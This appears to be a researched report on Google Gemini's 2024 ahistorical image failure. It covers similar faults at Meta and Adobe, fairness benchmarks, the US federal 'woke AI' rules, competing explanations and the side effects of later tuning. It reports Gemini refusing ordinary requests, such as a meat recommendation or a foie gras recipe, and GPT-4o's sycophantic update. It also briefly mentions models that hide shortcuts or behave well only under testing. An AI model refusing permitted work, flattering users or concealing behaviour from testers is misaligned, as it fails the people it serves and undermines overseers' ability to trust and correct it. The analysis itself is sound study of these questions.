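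| Measure | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Professions: skin tones 1–3 | 71% | 59% |
| Professions: skin tones 4–6 | 24% | 27% |
| Professions: skin tones 7–8 | 5% | 13% |
| Professions: skin tones 9–10 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Professions: people who looked female | 30% | 36% |
| Generic requests that produced only one sex | 50.0% | 15.5% |
| Generic requests that produced only one band of skin tones | 25.9% | 19.7% |

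Imagen 2 drew Gemini's pictures in February 2024, but it produced mostly light-skinned men when Google tested it by itself, as the Imagen 2 column shows. The variety in Gemini's popes and soldiers therefore almost certainly came from another part of the system, which the evidence about prompt rewriting also suggests.

This time, Google did test for the opposite error, too much variety. Its evaluators looked for pictures that clashed with a demographic term in the request, whether the user had stated the term outright or had implied it by naming a group whose make-up is defined by history or culture. A white farmer is an example of the first kind of request, and a pope of the second. Red-teamers also looked for "historical inaccuracies". But Google reported only that the model "matched user expected behavior", without giving the number of prompts or failures. Its published figures measure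 only whether there is enough variety.

These tests also covered only the image model. Google wrote that it expected further testing as it built Imagen 3 into products, and its report contains no results for Gemini as a whole.

### The Nano Banana models

Google's current image models are called Nano Banana. The first appeared in August 2025, a Pro version followed in November, and Nano Banana 2 came out on 26 February 2026 (Raisinghani, 2026, *Nano Banana 2*). Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* that Google began moving its picture editor to version 2.1 on 16 November, and that the new version was less likely to make edits the user hadn't asked for.

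Google has changed the design since 2024. It built Nano Banana 2 on a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, and the new model produces both text and pictures. The same model can therefore read a request for a pope and draw the picture, so Gemini no longer has to pass a rewritten description to a separate image model. A hidden instruction to vary people could still cause trouble, but the model would at least have the original request.

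Nano Banana 2 can also reason and search the web before it draws, much like the remedy Wan and colleagues tried when they added facts from Wikipedia to their prompts. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), reports scores for the factual accuracy of infographics, based on human comparisons, of 1,114 with reasoning and search and 1,074 without. If the scores follow the usual Elo scale, raters would prefer the version with reasoning and search about 56% of the time, a modest gain.

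The card advertises "historically accurate scenes", but also lists factuality and world knowledge among the model's remaining limits. It gives no figures on the race or sex of the people the model draws, in historical or other settings.

Outside tests provide more evidence about unspecified people. Balestri audited the first Nano Banana and found that almost everyone it drew was white. He deliberately left age, profession and context out of his prompts, so his results can't show how the model would draw a medieval pope. Nano Banana 2 may still have some of the old caution, since it often returned no picture for neutral prompts about race in *IMPLICIT-Bench*. On this evidence, Google's newer models don't force variety into every picture, but it is much less certain whether they get historical people right.

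### The same fault at Meta and Adobe

On 1 March 2024, eight days after Google's pause, reporters found similar errors in Imagine, an image generator that Meta had built into Instagram and Facebook direct messages. Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) described Black popes and racially mixed Founding Fathers. The prompt "A group of people in American colonial times" produced Asian women, and a request for professional American football players produced only women. Meta had blocked some words, including "Nazi" and "slave". Imagine also did not respond to "pope", but it did respond to a request for a group of popes.

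In two of these results, unlike Gemini's, everyone in the picture had the same unexpected trait. Perhaps Meta's system applied one label to everyone in each picture, as OpenAI's had done when it added "black" or "female" to prompts in 2022. Meta did not immediately comment, so this is a guess.

The fault in Meta's image generator may not have lasted long. PetaPixel's *Meta’s AI Image Generator Accused of Making ‘Woke’ Pictures Like Google* (2024) reports that by Monday 4 March the same prompts were producing more accurate pictures of the Founding Fathers and football players, and suggests that Meta had fixed the problem over the weekend. Chance variation is less likely to explain an improvement in both than in one alone.

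Later that month, Albergotti (2024) tried similar prompts on Adobe's image generator, Firefly, in *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini*. Firefly drew Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany, Black Vikings, and Black men and women at the constitutional convention of 1787. When he asked for a comic book character who was an old white man, he got one, along with a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman.

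An Adobe customer had complained of almost the same thing in May 2023, nine months before Gemini's failure. The customer wanted an elderly white man for a comic and kept getting one Black, one Hispanic, one Asian and one white character. Both sets contain four different types of person. If Firefly had picked each picture independently from four equally likely types, a set of four would have included every type only 9% of the time ($4!/4^4 \approx 0.094$). People tend to share striking examples, so this isn't a fair sample, but it suggests that Firefly was designed to spread each set across groups, even when the user had named one.

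Adobe called the pictures "inadvertently off base" and said it could fix such problems by retraining or by adjusting filters. It added that Firefly was not meant for photorealistic depictions of historical events. That limit is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the request for an old white man in a comic, because a comic isn't photorealistic.

### What the recurrence says about the cause

Albergotti took the Firefly results as evidence against the popular theory that Google's politics had caused the failure. Adobe was a more traditional company, without Google's history of employee activism, and it had trained Firefly on stock and licensed pictures. He thought the technology was at fault, because models had trouble distinguishing pictures that called for variety from those that called for historical accuracy. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, thought Google's culture was to blame and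 cited Gemini's written answers, such as its refusal to promote meat.

The difference in data was smaller than Albergotti believed. A month later, Bloomberg Government's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (2024) revealed that Adobe had trained Firefly partly on images from competitors' generators. This weakens his argument only slightly. Image models trained on web pictures usually draw too many white people, so shared training data is unlikely to explain Black Vikings.

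Because the fault recurred at other companies, it is unlikely that something specific to Google, such as Imagen 2, its data or its staff, caused the wrong pictures. A more obvious explanation is that the companies were all trying to correct the same skew, and a correction that ignores the subject of the picture will produce much the same errors whoever writes it.

This doesn't show that politics was irrelevant. Concern about diversity was common across American technology companies, and it presumably influenced both their decision to correct this skew and which errors they looked for in testing. The tests of Meta's and Adobe's products have no bearing on Thompson's best examples, which were text. The reporters also chose prompts that Gemini had already failed on, so their tests showed that the other products could fail in the same way, but not that they failed as often.

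Albergotti went too far when he called the problem inherent in the architecture of generative AI. Tom's Guide had generated plausible images of medieval English people by using Imagen 2 without Gemini, and the problem disappeared from Meta's product over a weekend, which would not have happened if it were inherent.

Google needed six months, while Meta needed only a weekend. Google could probably have deleted an instruction just as fast, but Imagen 2 would then have gone back to drawing mostly light-skinned men, the problem Google had started with. A proper repair had to keep the variety in pictures of dog walkers and remove it from pictures of popes, and Google needed a way to tell whether it had succeeded.

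### Why a repair is hard to score

Many published fairness tests reward variety whatever the subject, a flaw that Google's original review apparently shared. *INFELM* (2025) found that most of the image models it covered failed the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment law under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most favoured group's. The rule makes sense for pictures of office workers, but a generator that drew popes accurately would fail it because it would draw no women.

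Bochernitsan, Barros and Kupssinskü (2025), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs*, scored usefulness alongside fairness. They measured usefulness with CLIPScore, which rates how well a picture matches its prompt, and fairness with normalised entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups and $p_i$ is the share of pictures that show group $i$. With two groups, an even split scores 1, a split of 90 to 10 scores 0.47, and pictures of only one group score 0. The researchers found that the default settings of most models could be changed to improve one score without lowering the other. This can help a developer tune a model for open requests. But a generator that made half its popes women would get a perfect fairness score, and its CLIPScore might not fall much, since a woman in papal robes still looks a lot like a pope.

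Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argued that fairness research in general has this blind spot. They opened with Gemini's images of soldiers and added a text example in which Gemini recommended Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by treating all groups alike.

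Their own test has 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. In half of the questions the right answer depends on the group, and in the other half it doesn't. Four sets concern facts, such as when American law lets an employer take religion into account. The other four concern values, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. Wang and colleagues used two scores:

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C} \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

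Among questions where the groups differ, $A$ is the number where the model picks the right group, $B$ the number where it picks the wrong one, and $C$ the number where it says there is no difference. $D$ and $E$ count the questions where the groups should be treated alike but the model picks one anyway. Random guessing scores a third on both measures.

A developer needs both scores. Suppose that a model picks the right group in 100 of the 1,000 questions that call for one, and answers "no difference" to every other question. Its CtxtAware score is a perfect 1, but its DiffAware score is 0.1. A model that always picks a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, scores 1 on DiffAware and 0.5 on CtxtAware. Gemini's image feature in February 2024 was closer to the first model, since it handled a request for a pope much like a request for a dog walker.

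Wang and colleagues tested ten language models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores, but capability had no clear relationship with DiffAware scores. The DiffAware result is some evidence against Albergotti's prediction that better models would come closer to solving the problem, although the models tested are now two years old.

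The researchers also tried four prompts meant to reduce bias, such as a request to avoid stereotypes, on three of the larger models. The prompts lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation switched to "neither" when told to be fair. Questions about asylum were the exception, perhaps because the prompts made models more likely to grant a claim to one group than deny it to both. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware. Wang and colleagues doubted that any single prompt could make a model recognize when differences matter.

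This strongly supports the view that Gemini's fault was general, because it appeared in text, in other companies' models and with differently worded instructions. But multiple-choice answers may not predict what a model does when it writes freely or generates images, half of the sets are specific to the United States, and people can reasonably dispute the answers to the questions about values.

Historical pictures are also hard to test because the tester has to know what the right answer is. DoFaiR partly avoided this by naming specific events. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) studied ordinary life instead. They combined 100 activities with ten periods, from the seventeenth century to the twenty-first, in prompts such as "A person listening to music in the 18th century". Three openly available models generated ten pictures for each prompt, 30,000 in total.

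The mix of race and sex in these pictures often did not match what was plausible for the period. The three models also gave people headphones in the eighteenth century and a laptop in the 1930s. None of the models is known to have had a hidden instruction to vary people, so removing such an instruction does not guarantee historically accurate pictures. However, the prompts gave a date but no place, and the plausible mix for the eighteenth century is very different in Lagos and in Stockholm. The researchers also used a language model to estimate the plausible mix, so those estimates may contain that model's mistakes.

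In one of their side experiments, Stable Diffusion XL drew 93% of its seventeenth-century scenes as engravings, and it still drew 83% that way when the researchers explicitly asked for photorealism. An instruction too weak to override one model's defaults may be far too strong for another, so a developer has to test each combination of model and instruction.

### The American rules on "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* used the failure as an example without naming Gemini. It described a model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order attributed these changes to training that put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy, but most of the evidence points to an instruction instead. It also described "another" model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people, which closely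 resembles what Fox News Digital had reported about Gemini.

The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, but it doesn't restrict what companies may sell. "Truth-seeking" includes giving priority to historical accuracy. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet the second principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. If it breaks the contract terms and doesn't correct the problem, it may have to pay for removing its model.

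The White House budget office issued the detailed rules on 11 December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies to ask every seller for an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies may also ask about system prompts, filters, bias tests and any changes made by a reseller. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the guidance does not ban any particular model.

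Disclosure of system prompts is useful, since a reviewer who read an instruction to vary the people in every picture might have foreseen inaccurate pictures of popes. But the rules are weakest for image generators, the kind of product that prompted them. The order defines a language model as one that answers in natural language, and Vought told agencies to apply the guidance to image generators only "where practicable". The basic requirements also don't include any figures on how a model depicts people, and the Nano Banana 2 card has none.

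The order is also one-sided, but in the opposite direction from the fairness tests. It requires accuracy about historical people but does not require variety when a request doesn't specify what people should look like, so a generator that drew every dog walker as a white man could satisfy it. It also lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as a fault to prevent.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) instructed its buyers in May to require the two principles in all new orders for language models. The budget office's guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless the office decides otherwise.

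## Whether the behaviour could have been predicted, and whether it was trained

Google said it had not intended the wrong pictures or the refusals. But a company can fail to foresee something that an outsider would have spotted, and commentators disagreed about how foreseeable Gemini's behaviour was. If the behaviour came from a bad instruction, Google could simply delete the instruction. But if training had put the tendency into a model's weights, deleting an instruction would not have removed it, and the tendency might have affected other requests that nobody had thought to check.

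### What "unanticipated" can mean

A failure can surprise a product's designers, its reviewers, or an outsider who understands image generators and has seen the instruction. Such an outsider may notice at once what the designers missed, because the designers wrote the instruction with dog walkers and football players in mind.

Raghavan's statement "This wasn't what we intended" describes Google's aims, and his admission that the tuning "failed to account for" some cases suggests that the designers had not thought of them. He did not say whether a reviewer had noticed the problem before launch.

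For some requests, Google clearly anticipated the pictures but not the public's reaction. When users asked for "an American woman", Google wanted Gemini to show a range of people, and it defended that range in its first statement. Its apology for the historical pictures suggests that it had not expected Gemini to produce them.

The Gemini team may not have regarded some of what angered the public as a malfunction. According to Solana's anonymous sources, the team came to see the images of Black and Asian Nazis as the real mistake, because they offended people of colour, and did not regard the absence of white people as the problem. This account is second-hand and comes from a writer hostile to Google.

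Google may have foreseen some odd pictures and accepted them as the lesser error. A generator that drew only white doctors would also have drawn complaints, and Google had already been through a scandal over its photo app. If so, it would have roughly predicted the behaviour but badly misjudged the damage it would cause.

### Wong and Silver

In a widely read thread on X, Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, assumed that Google had wanted varied pictures of ordinary people and had never meant to show a varied group of people in Nazi uniform. If so, he argued, the political quarrel was missing a much bigger problem, which was that a leading AI company had given its system an instruction and got results it did not expect. He thought this was a bad sign for anyone hoping to control more powerful systems.

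In a post of 23 February, which Stratechery reproduced, Nate Silver wrote that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed". He called requests for groups such as Vikings or National Hockey League players "the base case, not an edge case", and questioned how Google had approved a product with "incredibly predictable behavior".

These views are more compatible than they sound, because Wong was describing what Google's staff expected and Silver what they should have expected. Both thought the system had done what Google told it to do.

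Silver's argument is strong for the popes and the soldiers. If a system adds a range of ethnicities to every description of a person, a request for a pope will produce popes of various ethnicities, and predicting that takes no understanding of neural networks. There was also a public precedent. In May 2023, an Adobe customer complained that Firefly kept varying a character he had described as an elderly white man.

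But Silver was writing after the pictures had spread, when the answer was easy to see. OpenAI's published warnings about rewritten prompts are a better test of whether the failure was predictable beforehand. OpenAI had been varying the people in its pictures for more than a year and had good reason to look for such errors. Its warnings described the general problem but never mentioned historical scenes, the example that later made the problem famous.

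"Base case" also needs some qualification. Silver was right that nobody had to trick Gemini, since naming a group and asking for a picture of it is about the simplest way to use an image generator. But a simple request can still be rare, and testers who type whatever occurs to them may never try it.

Wong has the better case on other parts of the behaviour. Someone who read an instruction to vary the people in every picture would not have guessed that Gemini would get a picture of a group of Founding Fathers mostly right and a picture of just one wrong, or that it would draw a Chinese couple but refuse to draw a white one.

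An experiment could show how predictable the historical errors were. Researchers would give the instruction to people who had never heard of the episode and ask them to list requests for which it would produce wrong images. If most named historical subjects within a few minutes, Silver would be right about those errors. Google's records could not settle his claim, because it concerns what a competent person could have foreseen, whether or not anyone at Google did.

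### An easy mistake at a careful company

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed with Silver that the mechanism was easy to predict, and he found the lapse alarming for that reason. Google had a reputation for releasing products slowly and cautiously. If such a company could ship such an obvious fault, he argued, no plan for controlling dangerous AI should depend on companies avoiding stupid mistakes. He assumed that Google had misjudged both the pictures and the reaction to them. He did not claim to know how much of each was involved, but thought that no mixture would be reassuring.

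The objection that Google could fix the fault does not defeat his argument, because he was concerned with whether companies apply the fixes they have. However, his argument is about organisations more than AI models. It also rests on one release by one company in a hurry, which is weak evidence of how often careful companies make such mistakes, or whether they would be as careless about a danger they took more seriously.

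Mowshowitz also suggested a fix in which the language model would first estimate how common a trait is among people in the requested setting, and the system would then vary the people accordingly. He thought he and one engineer could probably build this in a day and get about 99% of ordinary requests right. He doubted that anyone could reach 99.99% without much more computing power.

Wan and colleagues' results suggest that Mowshowitz was too optimistic, because facts from a language model's knowledge did not reliably restore the accuracy lost by adding a diversity prompt. However, their tests used harder cases than everyday requests and kept the diversity prompt, which Mowshowitz's method would have replaced. Even 99% accuracy may be too low for a popular product, since a million requests a day would produce 10,000 wrong pictures.

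### Mitchell's explanation, and the company's culture

Margaret Mitchell blamed the failure on Google not thinking through how people would use the product. In her Time article, she called Gemini's approach "one size fits all" and rejected the popular idea that AI ethics work had caused the failure, because she sees that work as largely anticipating such uses.

Her explanation fits what is known of Google's testing, which focused on racist stereotypes and offensive pictures. It also explains how the same behaviour could surprise the designers but seem obvious to Silver, who was thinking of a different kind of request.

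Parts of her explanation are guesswork, including the inference that Gemini contained a component for showing darker skin. She wrote that the report that led Google to fire her had warned of "exactly these kinds of issues" in text generation, but a general warning about language models is not a specific prediction about images of popes. Her explanation would also be incomplete if Solana's sources are right that people warned the team about "overdiversification", because that would mean someone had foreseen the problem and the team did not act on it.

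Ben Thompson's explanation in Stratechery could account for Google's staff either overlooking a problem that outsiders found obvious or hearing a warning without taking it seriously. He drew on the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, who argued that a company's basic assumptions become so familiar that its members stop debating them, and that culture can keep an organisation from knowing that it needs to change. Thompson compared Google to Microsoft, whose employees held a mock funeral for the iPhone in 2010 to celebrate a Windows phone that never caught up with it.

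Thompson changed his mind about Google's motive within a week. He first accused the company of timidity, saying it had made its models overcautious because it feared bad press. After seeing Gemini's written answers about politics, he decided that a timid company would not have let a chatbot express such opinions, and he blamed employees who wanted to tell users what to think. The answers are weak evidence of that motive, since a model can pick up opinions that nobody chose to give it.

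### The claim that Google intended it

In *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, Block and Reingold (2024) argued most strongly that the failure was intentional. Former Google employees they interviewed said it came from a culture that put diversity ahead of excellence. The employees described pressure to hire fewer white men and said engineers had to state the "DEI impact" (the effect on diversity, equity and inclusion) of even tiny software fixes. An anonymous former AI researcher said the model was "just a reflection of the people who trained it".

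The article does not describe any of these people as having worked on Gemini. Shaun Maguire, the most prominent of them, was a partner at Google's investment arm and left in 2019, more than four years before the launch. The firm called his claims about its hiring "baseless and factually inaccurate". David Kiferbaum was a business manager who left in 2023. They could describe the company's culture, but the article does not show that they knew what the Gemini team expected its system to draw.

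"Intended" can also mean several things. Google openly intended to vary the people in its pictures, which is clear without a former employee's account. The interviews contain no evidence that it intended to vary popes and German soldiers. The pictures also fit poorly with an intention to leave white people out altogether. Block and Reingold wrote that requests for popes, Nazis, knights and Founding Fathers produced only people of colour, but Robertson got mostly white Founding Fathers, and a colleague's German soldiers included a white man.

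The researcher's remark is also too simple. When Google tested Imagen 2 by itself, the model drew mostly light-skinned men, which reflected little of the politics that the former employees described. A model's defaults depend heavily on its data, and the people who train it may spend much of their time trying to counteract those defaults.

The stories about culture better support Mitchell. If engineers had to consider diversity in every small change, they would probably have noticed too little diversity sooner than too much. Such one-sided checking could produce these pictures without anyone wanting them.

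Records from before the launch on 1 February could separate most of these explanations:

| What the record might show | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Testers tried historical requests and got accurate pictures | Wong's: the behaviour was hard to predict, even with sensible tests |
| Nobody tried historical requests | Mitchell's: Google had not worked through the likely uses |
| Testers reported wrong pictures, but the report never reached the people who approved the launch | Mowshowitz's: the organisation failed at something easy |
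| The people who approved the launch saw the wrong pictures and accepted them | The former employees': Google knew what it was releasing |

Even proof that the approvers had accepted the pictures would not show why. They might have wanted varied popes, or they might have tolerated them to get varied doctors. A written standard for historical pictures, or messages in which the approvers discussed them, would show which, but nobody has published either.

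### An instruction or a trained tendency

The simplest way to tell whether a behaviour comes from an instruction or from the model's training is to remove the instruction, send the same requests again and see how much of the behaviour remains.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 requests for a pope go wrong with the instruction to vary people, and six go wrong without it. The instruction would account for 54 of the 60 errors. The other six might be ordinary mistakes, since image models get historical details wrong anyway. If 55 still went wrong without the instruction, the cause would be mostly in the model's weights.

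This test can still mislead, because training also determines how a model follows instructions. Given a rule to vary people, one model might recognise that it makes no sense for medieval popes, while another applies it anyway. Removing the rule would cure both, although only one of them had the fault. Testers therefore need to try the same instruction with a different model as well:

| Source of the fault | Remove the instruction and keep the model | Keep the instruction and change the model |
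|---|---|---|
| An instruction that any model would follow into error | Fault disappears | Fault remains |
| A tendency in the model's weights | Fault remains | Fault disappears |
| A trained habit of following instructions too literally | Fault disappears | Fault disappears if the new model makes sensible exceptions |

Google's word "tuning" could cover any of these. Raghavan distinguished the Gemini app from Google's "underlying AI models", which suggests that the fault lay in something added for the app, but he then blamed "the model" for the refusals. He also said that all large language models hallucinate, or make things up, which confuses matters further because he attributed the wrong pictures to Google's tuning. In his memo, as quoted by Michigan Public (2024), Pichai promised "technical recommendations" without saying what they would change.

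The Dispatch said it was unclear whether the bias was deliberate or an accident of over-optimisation, which happens when a developer trains a model so hard to earn a reward, such as the approval of human raters, that it starts to do things the developer never meant to encourage. The article also noted that Google had filtered "high-risk content" out of Gemini's training data, and raised the possibility that this included conservative opinions, but offered no evidence. If Google had filtered out those opinions, the bias would have been in the model before any tuning, and editing an instruction could not have removed it.

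### Applying the test to the wrong pictures

Outsiders could not test Gemini without its instruction, but some of the evidence comes close. Tom's Guide used Imagen 2 without Gemini and got plausible medieval English people, so the tendency was probably not in the image model's weights. Wan and colleagues showed that a sentence asking for diversity was enough to make another company's model produce less accurate historical pictures. These results and the leaked instruction make an instruction the most likely cause.

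Solana's sources said that the small language model that rewrote requests had learned to do so through further training. They said Google had given another language model a "preamble" about diversity, several pages long, had it produce example rewrites, and then trained the small model on those examples.

The training method was LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap way to change a model. The developer leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If $W$ is one of the model's tables of weights, the new model uses

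$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are much smaller tables. For a $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, $B$ and $A$ might have 65,536 numbers between them, which is 0.4% as many. As long as the developer keeps the addition separate, removing it restores the original model exactly.

If this account is right, the small model could have added ethnicities to requests even with no instruction in its prompt. Deleting the preamble after training would have changed nothing, and Google would have had to remove the trained addition or train a new one. The tendency would count as a trained disposition, though a narrow one in a part of the system that only rewrote requests.

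This kind of training could also explain how a sensible instruction produced foolish results. Suppose the preamble told the model not to add an ethnicity to historical people, but only one training example in a hundred was historical. A small model that learned to add an ethnicity every time would match 99% of its examples. Someone who read the preamble would have wrongly predicted that the finished system would draw popes accurately. That would support Wong, because the error would have arisen in training rather than in the instruction. But nobody has published the preamble or the examples, so this is only a possibility.

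The leaked instruction does not rule out Solana's account. The main Gemini model might have had a short instruction about ethnicity and also passed its requests to a small model that had learned the same behaviour. In that case, removing either the instruction or the small model would have reduced the errors without ending them.

Gemini's answer about the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor suggests that training made it follow instructions too literally, since OpenAI's system had a similar rule and could still make a sensible exception. The explanation therefore includes both the wording of an instruction and how much weight the model gives it compared with the user's words and the facts.

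### Applying the test to the refusals

The refusals are harder to trace to an instruction about pictures. When Google switched off images of people on 22 February, it also stopped whatever rewriting those images involved. This was a rough test of whether the rewriting caused the refusals, and Gemini kept refusing or evading written requests. It gave Silver the evasive comparison of Musk and Hitler on 25 February, and on 27 February it still would not recommend eating more meat.

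Other examples also had nothing to do with drawing people. The New York Times column cited Tim Carney of the Washington Examiner, who found that Gemini would argue for having no children but not for having a large family. It refused on ethical grounds to give a recipe for foie gras, yet described cannibalism as an issue with many shades of grey. The columnist thought such answers looked like "a weird emanation of the A.I.'s underlying worldview".

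A trained disposition would explain why similar caution appeared across different subjects. A model that has learned from many examples to avoid endorsing anything contentious may also avoid endorsing foie gras. But a single broad sentence in Gemini's hidden instructions, such as one telling it to avoid promoting harm, could have had the same effect. Turning off image generation would not have removed an instruction that governed text.

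Google changed several of the written answers within days, which is easier to do with an instruction or a filter than by retraining. That doesn't prove the original caution came from an instruction or a filter, because a company can quickly block a bad answer without removing the tendency behind it.

"Worldview" is probably too strong a word. People chose and shared Carney's examples because they were striking, and some of the refusals disappeared on a second attempt. A worldview would have to show up consistently when someone rephrased the question or asked for the opposite argument. To show that it was trained, a tester would also have to find it in the model with all hidden instructions and filters removed. Google could have run this test at any time, but outsiders could not.

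An instruction is the best-supported cause of the pictures, and the main rival explanation is Solana's account of a trained rewriter. Training is at least as likely as an instruction to have caused the refusals. The difference matters for the American rules on buying AI because a buyer can't learn anything about trained behaviour from a disclosed system prompt.

### From wrong pictures to the problem of checking motivations

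Wong and Mowshowitz both thought that the episode had implications for much more powerful systems. Their concern leads to a broader argument, that developers will find it harder to verify a trained system's motivations than its capabilities. A capability is something the system can do. A motivation, in this sense, is a lasting tendency that determines what it does with its capabilities. The argument runs as follows:

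1. A tester can show that a system has a capability by watching it succeed a few times.
2. To show that its motivations are acceptable, a tester has to establish how it will behave in situations that nobody has tried.
3. Google wanted Gemini to vary people only where variety made sense, and it released the feature after testing.
4. Gemini behaved differently in response to ordinary requests.
5. So tests that satisfied a leading developer revealed what the system could do and missed what it tended to do.
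6. Developers of more capable systems rely on similar tests, and they cannot reliably read a system's tendencies from its weights.
7. Motivations are therefore harder to verify than capabilities.

The difference between the first two premises can be large. One good picture proves that a model can draw a pope. But to be 95% confident that a system misbehaves less than once in $N$ requests, a tester has to run about $3N$ random tests without a failure, or about 30,000 tests for a limit of one in 10,000. The result applies only to the mix of requests tested, so it offers little reassurance if users ask for different things.

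But the comparison slightly exaggerates how much harder motivations are to test. Showing that a system *cannot* do something dangerous is also hard, because the claim covers every situation and a tester may have failed to find the right prompt. It is easy to show that a capability or a bad tendency is present and hard to show that either is absent. Motivations seem harder partly because developers usually want to show that bad ones are absent.

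This episode also illustrates that different causes can produce the same behaviour. A model following a bad instruction and a model with a trained tendency would both draw a varied group of popes, and almost three years later outsiders still cannot say for certain which one Google had. Capabilities rarely pose this problem, because a picture of a pope shows that the system can draw one, whatever the reason it did so.

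The third premise depends on Google's own account. Raghavan described the company's aims clearly, but if people had warned the team before launch, Google may have released the feature knowing it did not meet those aims. The fourth premise is well established, because reporters reproduced the errors themselves.

The argument is weakest at the fifth and sixth steps. Google's testers probably never tried historical requests, and there is no sign that they did and got a misleading result, so the failure is poor evidence that testing is difficult. If an instruction caused the pictures, they are also weak evidence about motivations that come from training. A component that adds an ethnicity to every description is applying a rule. If that fails to produce varied people, it does not look for another way, as a system with a goal might. The refusals are more relevant because they are more likely to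 have come from training, but their cause is less certain.

The main objection to using Gemini as an example of an unforeseen side effect is that the fault was easy to find. Without special skill or access to the weights, users typed "pope" or "Viking", and many saw the problem on the first attempt. On this view, if five ordinary prompts can reveal a tendency, Google could easily have checked for it and merely neglected to.

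Defenders of the argument can reply that the prompts were easy to try only after someone had thought of them. Before launch, the testers could have tried countless requests, and requests for images of popes did not stand out. A developer can easily test for a problem it suspects, but it has no way to know which problems it has failed to consider.

That reply is only partly convincing for Gemini, because testers could have worked out where to look from the instruction itself. A tester who reads a rule to vary the people in images can ask when variety would be wrong, and groups with a fixed make-up are among the first answers. This method works when the rule is written in plain words, but much less well when a model has picked up a habit from thousands of examples, because there may be no rule to read and no obvious exception to try.

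As far as anyone knows, Gemini also behaved the same way whether or not it was being tested, so a tester who entered the right prompt in January would have seen the same popes that users saw in February. The people who worry most about verifying motivations are concerned about a different kind of system, one that can detect when it is being tested and behaves well only then. A tester could give such a system exactly the right prompt and still not find the fault.

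## How well developers have predicted the side effects of later tuning

A developer who changes a model's weights has no written rule to check, so they have to judge the effect from the training data, experience and tests. Developers and researchers have misjudged it in several cases since 2024. OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Researchers trained a model on insecure code and found that it became hostile on unrelated subjects. Google found that a penalty for taking shortcuts had made a model less likely to mention them. People wrote about these cases because they were surprising, so they are poor evidence of how often tuning goes wrong, but they show how developers missed the effects.

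### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered people and also tried to please them by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a model can acquire this tendency, called sycophancy, by exploiting quirks in the people who judge its answers, so that the answers seem to improve when they haven't.

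OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, newer data and feedback from users. In this stage of training, reward signals score the model's answers, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had good reason to think this would help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* states that the update was meant to make the default personality feel "more intuitive and effective". OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it.

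OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward for an answer is

$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{user}}$$

where $w$ is the weight of user approval. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.6 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The candid answer earns the higher total as long as $w$ is below 0.4. If three changes each have the effect of adding 0.15 to $w$, starting from zero, any one or two of them leave the candid answer ahead. All three bring $w$ to 0.45, and training starts to favour flattery. A team that tested each change separately would see no sign of this.

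OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its automated tests "generally looked good", and a small group of users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the Model Spec, the company's published standard for its models, discourages it. But none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the company had not told the expert testers to look for it. OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

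The user trial was especially unlikely to reveal this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the product. The new reward signal had trained the model to earn the same kind of approval, so a more flattering model was likely to do better in the trial. Similarly, a diversity test that only sets a minimum can't detect when a model adds too much diversity.

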